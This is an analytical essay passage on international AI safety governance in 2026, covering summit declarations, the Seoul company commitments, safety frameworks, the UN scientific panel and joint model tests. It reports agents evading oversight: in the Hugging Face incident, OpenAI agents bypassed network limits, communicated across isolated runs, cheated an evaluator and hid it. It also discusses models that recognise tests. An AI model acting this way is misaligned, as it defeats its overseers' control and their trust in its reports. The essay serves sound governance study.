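The published versions of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) differ on verification. The Élysée's text and the Dutch version both say that the participants saw an urgent need for results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version leaves out verification. The omission may be a drafting slip, and it makes little practical difference because the word does not appear again in the commitments. The outside evaluators that the Call mentions would assess models, not whether governments and companies have kept their commitments.

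CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says that the Call lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc. That seems right, because the signatories set no common limit on the risk a model may pose. Without one, no test result would put a developer in breach.

In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued that companies should have to agree to the Call's principles to gain access to markets. This would give the pledge some force, because companies that refused would be denied access. France could not easily do this alone, since it shares a single market with the rest of the EU. Someone would also have to rewrite phrases such as "where appropriate" into rules that a customs officer or a court could apply.

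### The Bridgetown summit

The UN and Barbados held their Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. It gave more attention than the earlier meetings to countries that use AI but have no frontier developers. Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Global Dialogue in July had never taken part in a discussion on AI before (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026).

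Guterres asked UN member states to begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. He wants it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that could not otherwise put these into practice. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged states to develop the framework within a year.

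UN Secretary-General António Guterres's call for a framework is the only one of the autumn's appeals with a deadline. It is addressed to every UN member, including the United States and China, but he cannot make any of them take part. A framework could mean anything from a treaty with inspectors to another set of principles. Guterres spoke of "independent evaluation and oversight" without saying who would oversee companies or what would happen to one that refused.

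The summit's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua also reports a proposal for regional pools of the processors that run AI models. Investment of this kind would improve a country's ability to observe, because it could test models itself instead of relying on what developers tell it, but would do little for its ability to act.

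Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that a frontier developer should owe compensation when its agent breaks into a Barbadian bank, and that her government needs a "kill switch" to block the developer's models in an emergency. She argued that this power should be "a condition of the sale". The switch would protect Barbados from a model it had bought, but would not stop an agent attacking from abroad. A country with fewer than 300,000 people also has little bargaining power over a company that could do without its business, though a group of small states buying together would have more.

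### Are the declarations empty?

The texts make it easy to be sceptical of summit declarations. Companies and governments choose their own verbs, and they pick ones that cannot be broken, such as "recognize" and "explore". Deadlines can pass with little notice. The Seoul ministers wanted proposals on thresholds before the French summit, but there were none by then, and nobody was responsible for asking why. The governments with the most influence over frontier AI can stay away, or return once the wording is soft enough. A sceptic might add that declarations do some harm, because signing one makes a minister look busy and reduces the pressure to pass a law.

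Defenders reply that this judges declarations by a standard they were never meant to meet. International rules usually start with people agreeing on what the problem is and what to call it. A summit gives officials a deadline and brings a subject to the attention of leaders who would otherwise ignore it. It can also set up institutions that continue after it ends. On this view, the important effects appear years later and in other documents. The Paris Call, for instance, names the Seoul company commitments, the Security Council meeting of September 2026 and the Call for Control among the efforts that prepared the ground for it.

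A citation of that kind shows only that the drafters knew the history. To support their claim, the defenders need a declaration old enough for its effects to show, and the best candidate is Bletchley, now three years old.

### What Bletchley led to

The clearest result is the International AI Safety Report. Governments at Bletchley backed a review of the science led by Yoshua Bengio, and his team delivered an interim version in time for Seoul. Without the summit, a report backed by so many governments, including China's, probably would not have appeared so soon.

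The summit series is another direct result. The Bletchley summit was about safety. By the Paris and New Delhi summits, the hosts had moved on to investment, access and development, which matter a great deal to most of the world, and safety had become one topic among many. The autumn appeals of 2026 returned the focus to safety, probably more because of that summer's break-ins than because of the 2023 declaration.

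The evidence is weaker for crediting Bletchley with the first AI institutes, as its defenders also do. The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had set up months earlier, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced it shortly before the summit opened. The United States announced its own during the summit, two days after President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI. Both countries would quite likely have created something similar anyway, though the summit may have hurried them, since a host wants results to present. On the second day, without China, a smaller group of governments and companies also agreed that governments should help test new models before release. The British and American institutes later tested some new models with the companies' permission.

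The Bletchley declaration gave 28 governments a common definition of "frontier AI", a term already in use. Its signatories also wrote of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Three years later, the signatories of the Paris Call could write of "loss of control" and expect other governments to understand. This shared vocabulary is a modest gain, but officials will need it to agree on what counts as an incident.

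The Bletchley summit did not demonstrably lead to any binding duty on developers. The EU's AI Act does impose such duties, but the European Commission proposed it in 2021, more than two years before the summit. The Bletchley declaration stated that developers bear a strong responsibility for the safety of their systems, but this did not prevent the break-ins of 2026.

Summit declarations have had some effect, but the oldest example, Bletchley, does not yet support the claim that they grow into controls. The parts of Bletchley that survived each had someone responsible for them. The scientific report had a chairman, a staff paid by the British government and a delivery date, and each institute had a government that wanted it. The thresholds promised in Seoul were the joint responsibility of 27 countries and the EU, and nothing had come of them by the time they were due.

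By that test the autumn's main proposals look fragile. No government has taken charge of designing the institution in the Call for Control. Guterres's framework is due in November 2027, but he leaves office at the end of December 2026, and his successor may have other priorities. The United Kingdom might take on some of the work, since it holds the 2027 presidency of the G20, whose members include the United States and China. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) says that AI will be at the top of the agenda and that Britain wants to advance international standards, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said he would like to broker a global agreement. But the G20 has no permanent staff, so another organization would have to take over anything agreed there before the presidency passes on.

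## Company pledges without an enforcer: the Seoul commitments

In Seoul, ministers promised to work on shared thresholds, and 16 companies promised to set their own. The companies signed by name and accepted a deadline, so outsiders can check which ones kept their promise.

What they signed was a pledge, a public statement of what a company intends to do. A company that breaks one may lose customers, staff or goodwill. It may even end up in court if the statement misled customers or investors, but nobody can normally force it to do what it said. Other arrangements bind a company more tightly:

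- A command comes from an authority that can punish disobedience, whether or not the company agreed to obey. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades that outside experts give to AI companies, describes one from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its public release.
- A contract gives another party the right to sue. A hospital that pays for an AI service with certain safeguards can claim damages if the supplier leaves them out.
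- A licence condition is something a company must do to keep its permission to operate. An airline that neglects maintenance can lose the right to fly.

### What the companies promised

Nine of the sixteen companies were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, bringing the total to 20.

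AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it handles severe risks, by the French summit of February 2025. In it the company would:

1. assess the risks of its frontier models, including before deployment;
2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them;
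3. explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds;
4. say what it would do if a model reached them.

The strongest promise in the document is in its fourth item, where the companies commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. The developers who signed the Paris Call in 2026 named no condition for stopping.

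The opening paragraph also allows the companies to change their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", as long as they explain the changes publicly. The promise not to develop or deploy is in paragraph IV, so the text, read literally, lets a company withdraw even that promise if it publicly gives its reasons.

### Who does what

The commitments describe a whole control loop, and the company performs almost every part of it.

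| Step | Who does it | Part for anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Set the threshold | The company | Input from "trusted actors", including the home government "as appropriate" |
| Measure the model | The company | The company considers outside evaluations "as appropriate" |
| Decide whether the model has crossed the threshold | The company | None |
| Learn of a breach | The company | General reports to the public; more detail to the home government and others "as appropriate" |
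| Stop or fix the model | The company | None |
| Punish a failure to stop | Nobody | None |

The company decides what is appropriate. The text also defines a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters, so country B in the hospital example has no role in the process. Even the United Kingdom, which announced the commitments with South Korea, is not Google's home government, although Google DeepMind has its offices in London.

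One clause leaves room for a level above national regulators. In it, the companies said their thresholds should align with relevant international agreements that their home governments have joined. If the Seoul ministers had agreed on thresholds, the companies would already have promised to respect them.

The people responsible for a company's revenue usually also make the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which body, if any, could halt a deployment at Google DeepMind without the executives' agreement.

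This matters more because the measurements are often unclear. In a post on its revised policy, Anthropic (2026) said that some of its models had clearly approached its thresholds but that it often could not tell whether they had passed them. Its models do well on most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it cannot confidently claim that the danger is low, but the tests do not prove that it is high either. Laboratory trials could help, but by the time they finish, the company has more powerful models. A company in that position has to make a judgement, and it has a short-term incentive to decide that a model has not passed the threshold, because deciding that it has could mean months of work and the loss of a product launch.

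### Who published a framework

Many signatories met their commitments late or only in part. A week after the French summit, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original 16 signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not fully met their commitments.

According to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, 12 companies had published a framework by March 2025, and the number was still 12 in December. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices instead, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers were still asking Mistral AI and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to publish a framework.

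Sixty percent of the signatories did what they had promised, at least on paper. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the pledge does not explain every case.

Some published frameworks also omit parts of what the companies promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve frameworks and found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. The other four had no rule for stopping the development of a model, although all twelve companies had signed a text that contains one.

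*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% for the fullest possible treatment. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best treatment of each criterion would have scored 51%, so companies could improve considerably by adopting measures from one another's frameworks.

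No company reached 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development, so an outsider cannot show that a company has broken these commitments.

The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and Stelling and colleagues graded documents rather than behaviour, so a careful company that writes little would do badly. They also disclose that their employer, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which came third. But the Future of Life Institute used a different method, with seven reviewers who also looked at testing, incidents and governance, and its results were not much better. The highest overall grade in July 2026 was Anthropic's C+. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic received B-, OpenAI C+, Google DeepMind C, Meta C- and Mistral AI F.

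A company can also remove a threshold after a model has passed it. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. In August it published a final framework without them. xAI broke no rule, because the thresholds were only in a draft. A regulator that had approved those thresholds could have asked the company why it removed them.

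### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document where it usually reports its safety tests. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) noted in April that Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on all major new models. Google published a short card 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added a 17-page version, which described significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. This version mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

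*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported in August that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter, organised by the activist group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of violating its safety commitments. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked the model. However, it confirmed that the institute had received the model only after the release. In April, Google had defended the missing model card by calling the release experimental.

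The text of the Seoul commitments does not settle the argument. Google promised to assess risks before deployment, and said it had. It promised to report publicly on what its models can do, but the text sets no deadline. It also promised to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks, "if at all". The parliamentarians have a good case that a safety report is of little use to the public a month after people have started using the model, but Google can answer that it never promised to publish on the day of release.

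In 2024, Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the ministry answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). Fifteen months later, Google and 60 British legislators interpreted the agreements in opposite ways, and nobody had the job of deciding which interpretation was right.

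No international body could have done much either. The British institute could test the model only with Google's permission, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models did not yet apply. But a body with authority to interpret the commitments could have resolved this dispute without inspectors or a power to fine. It could have ruled on whether an experimental release counts as a deployment and whether the report must come out with the model. Companies and critics would then have known what the next release required.

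### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. The company described the framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the framework with a version that omits this commitment.

Its main reason was competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company also said that governments had been slow to act, that the ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade others, and that it could not meet some of the old policy's later requirements alone. Its example was security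 against the most capable state hackers, which a report by the research organisation RAND found to be "currently not possible".

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish reports every three to six months on the overall risk of its models, including some it uses only internally.

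Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that they were also worried at first. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning because it is costly, and that a report that calls the risk unacceptable but justifies going ahead will not have the same effect. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the reports.

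On balance, though, Williams and Freund came to see the change more favourably. A footnote in the old promise let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protections. They doubted the company would ever have paused, and they preferred an honest policy to one it would not follow. They also pointed out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

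This defence is reasonable, but it strengthens the case for distrusting pledges. If the best-known promise to pause was never likely to produce a pause, other companies' versions deserve no more confidence. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their promises to pause. In December 2025, METR counted eight companies whose frameworks had conditions for halting development, and these three and Anthropic make up half of them.

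No international body could have prevented Anthropic's change. The change probably did not breach the Seoul commitments, since the company publicly gave its reasons. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, as any company is.

An international body could do more about the reason for the change. The new policy still promises a delay if Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet show that its own model is safe. It also promises one if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model has contained the risk of catastrophe, and its own safeguards are worse. The company admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition is met. A body that could inspect all the leading developers could supply that information. It would not need the power to order a pause, because its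 findings would trigger a promise the company had already made.

Other developers have put similar conditions on restraint. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. All three would want companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time and on terms that outsiders can verify. None has said what would start or end such a pause, or who would judge. A cynic could say that companies risk nothing by making such a promise, because nobody expects the conditions to be met. Williams and Freund make a milder version of this point, arguing that if Anthropic believes only collective rules can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for them. Creating the verification that the companies say they need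 would be the best way to find out whether they mean it.

### When pledges become law

Defenders of pledges argue that a public promise is useful even if a company's good faith is in doubt, because it gives journalists, employees and legislators something to hold the company to. Google published its model card after the press noticed that it was missing, although the company had said it would publish the card eventually. Anthropic says that its policy forced it to build better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons, and that other companies then built similar ones.

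This pressure works only if people pay attention. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post from May 2024, observed that hardly anyone read the existing frameworks or checked whether companies followed them. Mistral AI missed the February 2025 deadline and still has not published a framework, yet it signed the Paris Call in November 2026. Its failure to publish may have had other consequences, but the other signatories did not object to signing alongside it.

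The better argument for pledges is that legislators have used them as a starting point for regulation. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories whose models pose systemic risks to give the AI Office a safety framework. The framework must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. The Commission can enforce the underlying law with fines. Mistral AI signed the Code, so it may have to give the AI Office a safety framework, though it never published one.

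California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write and publish a framework, and to implement and comply with it. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

These laws change the later steps of the loop. Officials now learn some of what only the company knew, and they can punish the company. But the company still writes its own thresholds. A law that fines companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write loose ones, and "may consider" commits a company to almost nothing. The Code partly remedies this by requiring measurable levels. California's fine is also small for the largest developers, since a company with annual revenue of $50 billion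 takes in $1 million in about ten minutes.

Not every promise becomes a legal duty. Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so it could drop the promise to pause from its voluntary policy without necessarily changing what a regulator could enforce. California requires a developer to stop building a model it cannot make safe only if the developer's own framework says so.

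## A shared scientific picture for governments

A controller can have the legal power to stop a dangerous AI system and still act badly if its process model, the picture it works from, is wrong or out of date. Most governments can't build an accurate process model for frontier AI by themselves. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body of 40 experts, found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The panel and an older group of scientists, who produce the International AI Safety Report, both try to supply that picture.

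### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley asked for the report in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal has chaired it since. More than 30 people wrote the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and over 100 experts contributed to it. The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, provide the secretariat.

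Governments take part through an advisory panel, to which 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominated members. Outside specialists read the early drafts. The advisory panel then comments on the combined text, as do a group of senior researchers and reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers must consider all these comments but decide the final wording, so a government can object to a sentence but can't remove it. The writers should also say where experts disagree and why, according to the procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*.

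The report makes no policy recommendations, so no government has to defend a proposal at home. This makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to nominate members.

The countries that nominated members for the 2026 edition include China, India and the United Kingdom, but not the United States, which had nominated a member for the 2025 edition. The 2026 edition gives no reason for the absence. American researchers and companies helped write and review the text, and nominating a member doesn't commit a government to the findings. But the US government, which has legal power over most of the leading developers, had no formal part in the latest edition.

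### What the editions found

The first full International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, following an interim version in May 2024. It covered a wide range of harms, including bias, loss of privacy and environmental damage, and found that every available method of reducing the risks had serious limits. The text was finished in early December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced results from a new model, o3, that were well ahead of those in the report, so its chair, Yoshua Bengio, added a note about them before publication.

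The team issued two shorter updates in October and November 2025. The first dealt mainly with capabilities, and *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) covered technical safeguards and risk management. The updates were meant to keep decision-makers informed until the next full edition, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*.

That edition, in February 2026, concentrated on risks that arise from the most capable models. Bengio and colleagues reported that:

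- AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier, but still failed at some simple things.
- More of the improvement now came from work done after a model's initial training, so a regulator who judges models only by the size of that first training run will miss part of it.
- Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.
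- In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.
- Models had become better at telling a test from real use, so tests could miss dangerous capabilities.

They also describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

The February edition still seems to be the latest. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a November paper, cites it as current.

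### Does it describe the present state?

The report describes frontier AI in general. In the hospital example, the regulator in country B could have learned from it that agents sometimes exploit loopholes, but not that a particular agent was changing patients' records that weekend. An international controller might need less detail than a national regulator, but it would still need to know about the most capable models that exist.

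The report relies largely on published evidence, and developers decide much of what gets published. Even government experts mostly receive the test data that companies choose to share, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The leading developers also have stronger models that they have not released. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that before GPT-5.6 launched publicly in July 2026, OpenAI limited access to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess the model's capabilities. The US government, which took no formal part in the report's February edition, could therefore learn things about new models that the edition's readers could not.

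Test results may also mislead the people who do see them, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently once it is in use. Its score is then a little like the indicator light at Three Mile Island, which showed that a relief valve had been signalled to close when the valve was actually stuck open.

### Does it say what would happen if a government acted?

Bengio and colleagues confirm that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, so an order to withdraw such a model would achieve little. They also explain that users can still get past safeguards by rephrasing a harmful request or splitting it into smaller steps.

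It is much harder to find out how much compulsory testing, for example, would reduce the risk of a serious incident. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called the world's risk management frameworks immature, with "limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps". The UN panel found that dozens of governance instruments are already in use, but that their effectiveness is rarely measured.

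The writers can't do much about this, because most risk management was still voluntary when they wrote, and there were few binding rules whose effects anyone could have measured. The ban on recommendations isn't the obstacle, since a scientist can report that a law reduced accidents without advising anyone to copy it.

### How old is the evidence?

The February edition draws on evidence published before December 2025. Its newest evidence was about two months old on publication, and is at least a year old for an official who consults the report in December 2026.

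The UN panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks become roughly 20 to 40% longer in two months and three to eight times as long in a year. Other capabilities may improve more slowly, but a minister who takes the February figures as current will underestimate what agents can do.

The half-hour programming task is one example. By December 2026, leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is at least sixteen times as long, assuming an eight-hour day. The comparison is rough, because "reliably" in the February edition is a stricter standard than "often". But the gap matters to a regulator, because an agent that works for a day rather than half an hour gives its supervisor fewer chances to check the result and can do a lot of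 damage before the first check.

The second example concerns loss of control. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose such risks, though they were improving in relevant areas. In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face. Between May and July, OpenAI's agents had bypassed network restrictions, communicated between test runs that were supposed to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, and no human directed the individual steps.

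Whether this disproves the February statement depends on the definition of "loss of control". Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where nobody has a clear way to regain control, and people did stop the OpenAI agents. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, uses a broader definition that covers any case where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. The OpenAI agents come much closer to meeting that definition. The February statement may therefore still be correct under its own definition, but a government reassured by it would have been badly prepared for the summer. Two governments could also interpret the same incident differently because they had relied on different documents.

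### The UN's scientific panel

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the panel's *FAQ*, and the Secretary-General recommended 40 of them. No more than two members may have the same nationality. The panel covers only non-military AI and, like Bengio's writers, does not prescribe policy.

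The consensus had broken down by February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members. The United States demanded a recorded vote and called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN record of the meeting. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said helped to manage a state-owned bank. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

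The members serve in a personal capacity until 11 February 2029, and two of them are American. They elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. Two other members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the 2026 safety report. The overlap should help the two groups avoid duplicating work, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence for governments than agreement between two fully independent groups would be.

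The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after it first met. The report focuses more than the safety report does on countries that use AI but don't build it. For instance, companies give little attention to most of the world's 7,000 languages when they develop and test models, and models produce unsafe answers more readily in some of those languages than in English. The next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

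The panel's thematic briefs are quicker, but Oweke points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that they receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The brief on the Hugging Face break-in appeared on 21 September, about two months after the activity ended. That would be too slow to help a victim but is fast for an international scientific body.

### Disagreements about the risk

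At an event in New York on the day the brief came out, a reporter asked panel members about recent warnings that AI could wipe out humanity, including one from Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic. Panel member Joëlle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa said people talked about AI risk either as the arrival of killer robots or as something that hardly mattered, when the truth was more nuanced. Bengio wanted to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, which experts still disagree about.

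Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* presents the remarks as a warning against apocalyptic language. Barral and Ressa were criticising people outside the panel, and neither disputed the brief's findings, so this was more a difference of emphasis than a split. The difference may become more serious when the panel has to describe extreme risks in its next report. The September brief avoided some of the difficulty by giving no probability for a severe loss of control. Leaving it out is honest if nobody has a reliable estimate, but it leaves each government to make its own.

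Outside the panel, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) go further and dispute its account of what went wrong at OpenAI. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, they argue that the agents did what anyone should expect of a system with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak rules. They blame the company's security and oversight, and want governments to rely on existing liability law. The panel acknowledged that basic cybersecurity had been overlooked, but it was more worried that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do.

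This disagreement affects what a controller should do. If careless security caused the break-in, fines and damages may be enough to make companies more careful. If training produces agents that conceal their actions, even a careful company could have an accident, and a regulator would need to look at how the company trains its models. Both explanations could be true, but a regulator with limited staff has to decide which to pursue first.

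The panel's composition also makes it easier to dismiss. Four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in July that the panel had yet to show how it secures its independence. But excluding industry altogether would make it harder to find members who have worked with the most advanced models, because few people outside the companies have done so.

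### The climate precedent

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, gives governments a much larger role. They help to set its questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers. A government that has approved a summary can't easily dismiss the science afterwards, but each cycle takes six to seven years, which would be far too slow for AI. Governments also agreed that human activity was warming the planet and negotiated treaties about it, but this did not bring emissions under control. The world's annual carbon dioxide emissions are now more than 50% higher than in 1990, when the IPCC published its first assessment. Under the Paris Agreement each country chooses its own target, and nobody can penalise a country that misses it.

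Supporters of the AI panels can reply that governments need shared facts to reach any agreement, even if those facts don't guarantee one. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has said that "the world cannot govern what it cannot understand." Oweke draws a more hopeful lesson from climate change and biodiversity, where he thinks science with both credibility and political support has helped bring about collective action. The Paris Agreement is hard to imagine without the IPCC. Two governments that disagree about whether a model can help someone make a pathogen are unlikely to agree on a limit for such models, let alone on how to check it.

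The reply is right, but ignorance does not seem to be the main obstacle now. The Seoul ministers had the first full safety report before their deadline for setting thresholds, but still set none. Scientists can estimate how likely a model is to cause harm, but governments have to decide how much risk to accept. Guterres himself said at the launch of the UN panel's report, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026).

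Governments would still find it easier to act if they got a more detailed picture sooner. Before the UN panel existed, the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that a separate body should assess the risks of advanced AI every year, because the UN might be too slow to do it well. It suggested the network of AI institutes as one possible host. Unlike either group of scientists, the institutes test models themselves, sometimes jointly.

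## What the network of AI institutes measures together

Ten AI institutes and government offices founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. They came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) calls it a "forum" of technical organisations. The members planned to share research, test models together, agree on how to interpret the results and help other countries take part. The statement gives the network no powers over companies or governments.

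In December 2025 the network's members met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops the word "safety", and members said they would focus on the science of measurement.

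The network's members met again in Seoul in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) still listed the same ten members in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), and China is not one of them. Members can download and test Chinese models whose weights are public, but the network does not give them access to unreleased ones.

### Three joint tests

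| | Pilot, November 2024 | Language and hacking test, February 2025 | Agent test, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Unnamed models, open and closed |
| Leaders | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore, United Kingdom |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading, questions in 14 languages | Harmful requests in ten languages, hacking | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, hacking |

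The pilot tested whether three governments would get the same result when they gave one model the same test. It used benchmarks (standard sets of questions) that the institutes knew were probably too easy. At first the results differed. On the mathematics problems, the American institute measured 96.4% accuracy and Singapore's measured 89.9%, although both had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The institutes then exchanged code and logs and found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different methods to extract the final answer from the model's text (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

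The two teams' scores on the reading test differed because of their approaches, not because of a bug. The American team refined detailed instructions for the model and measured a score of 82.7 out of 100, while the British team gave it basic instructions and measured 73.3. Both choices are defensible, since they show what the model can do with and without help. But if a law had set a threshold at 80, the model would have crossed it in the American test and not in the British one.

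The model also did much worse in Yoruba and Swahili than in English, and the members looked at languages more closely in their next test. They translated over 6,000 prompts, most of them designed to draw out harmful answers. Singapore ran Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, and native speakers from the institutes judged the responses. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. On average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable, against 73.7% of the other's. They don't reveal which model was which, so a government choosing between the two cannot use the result.

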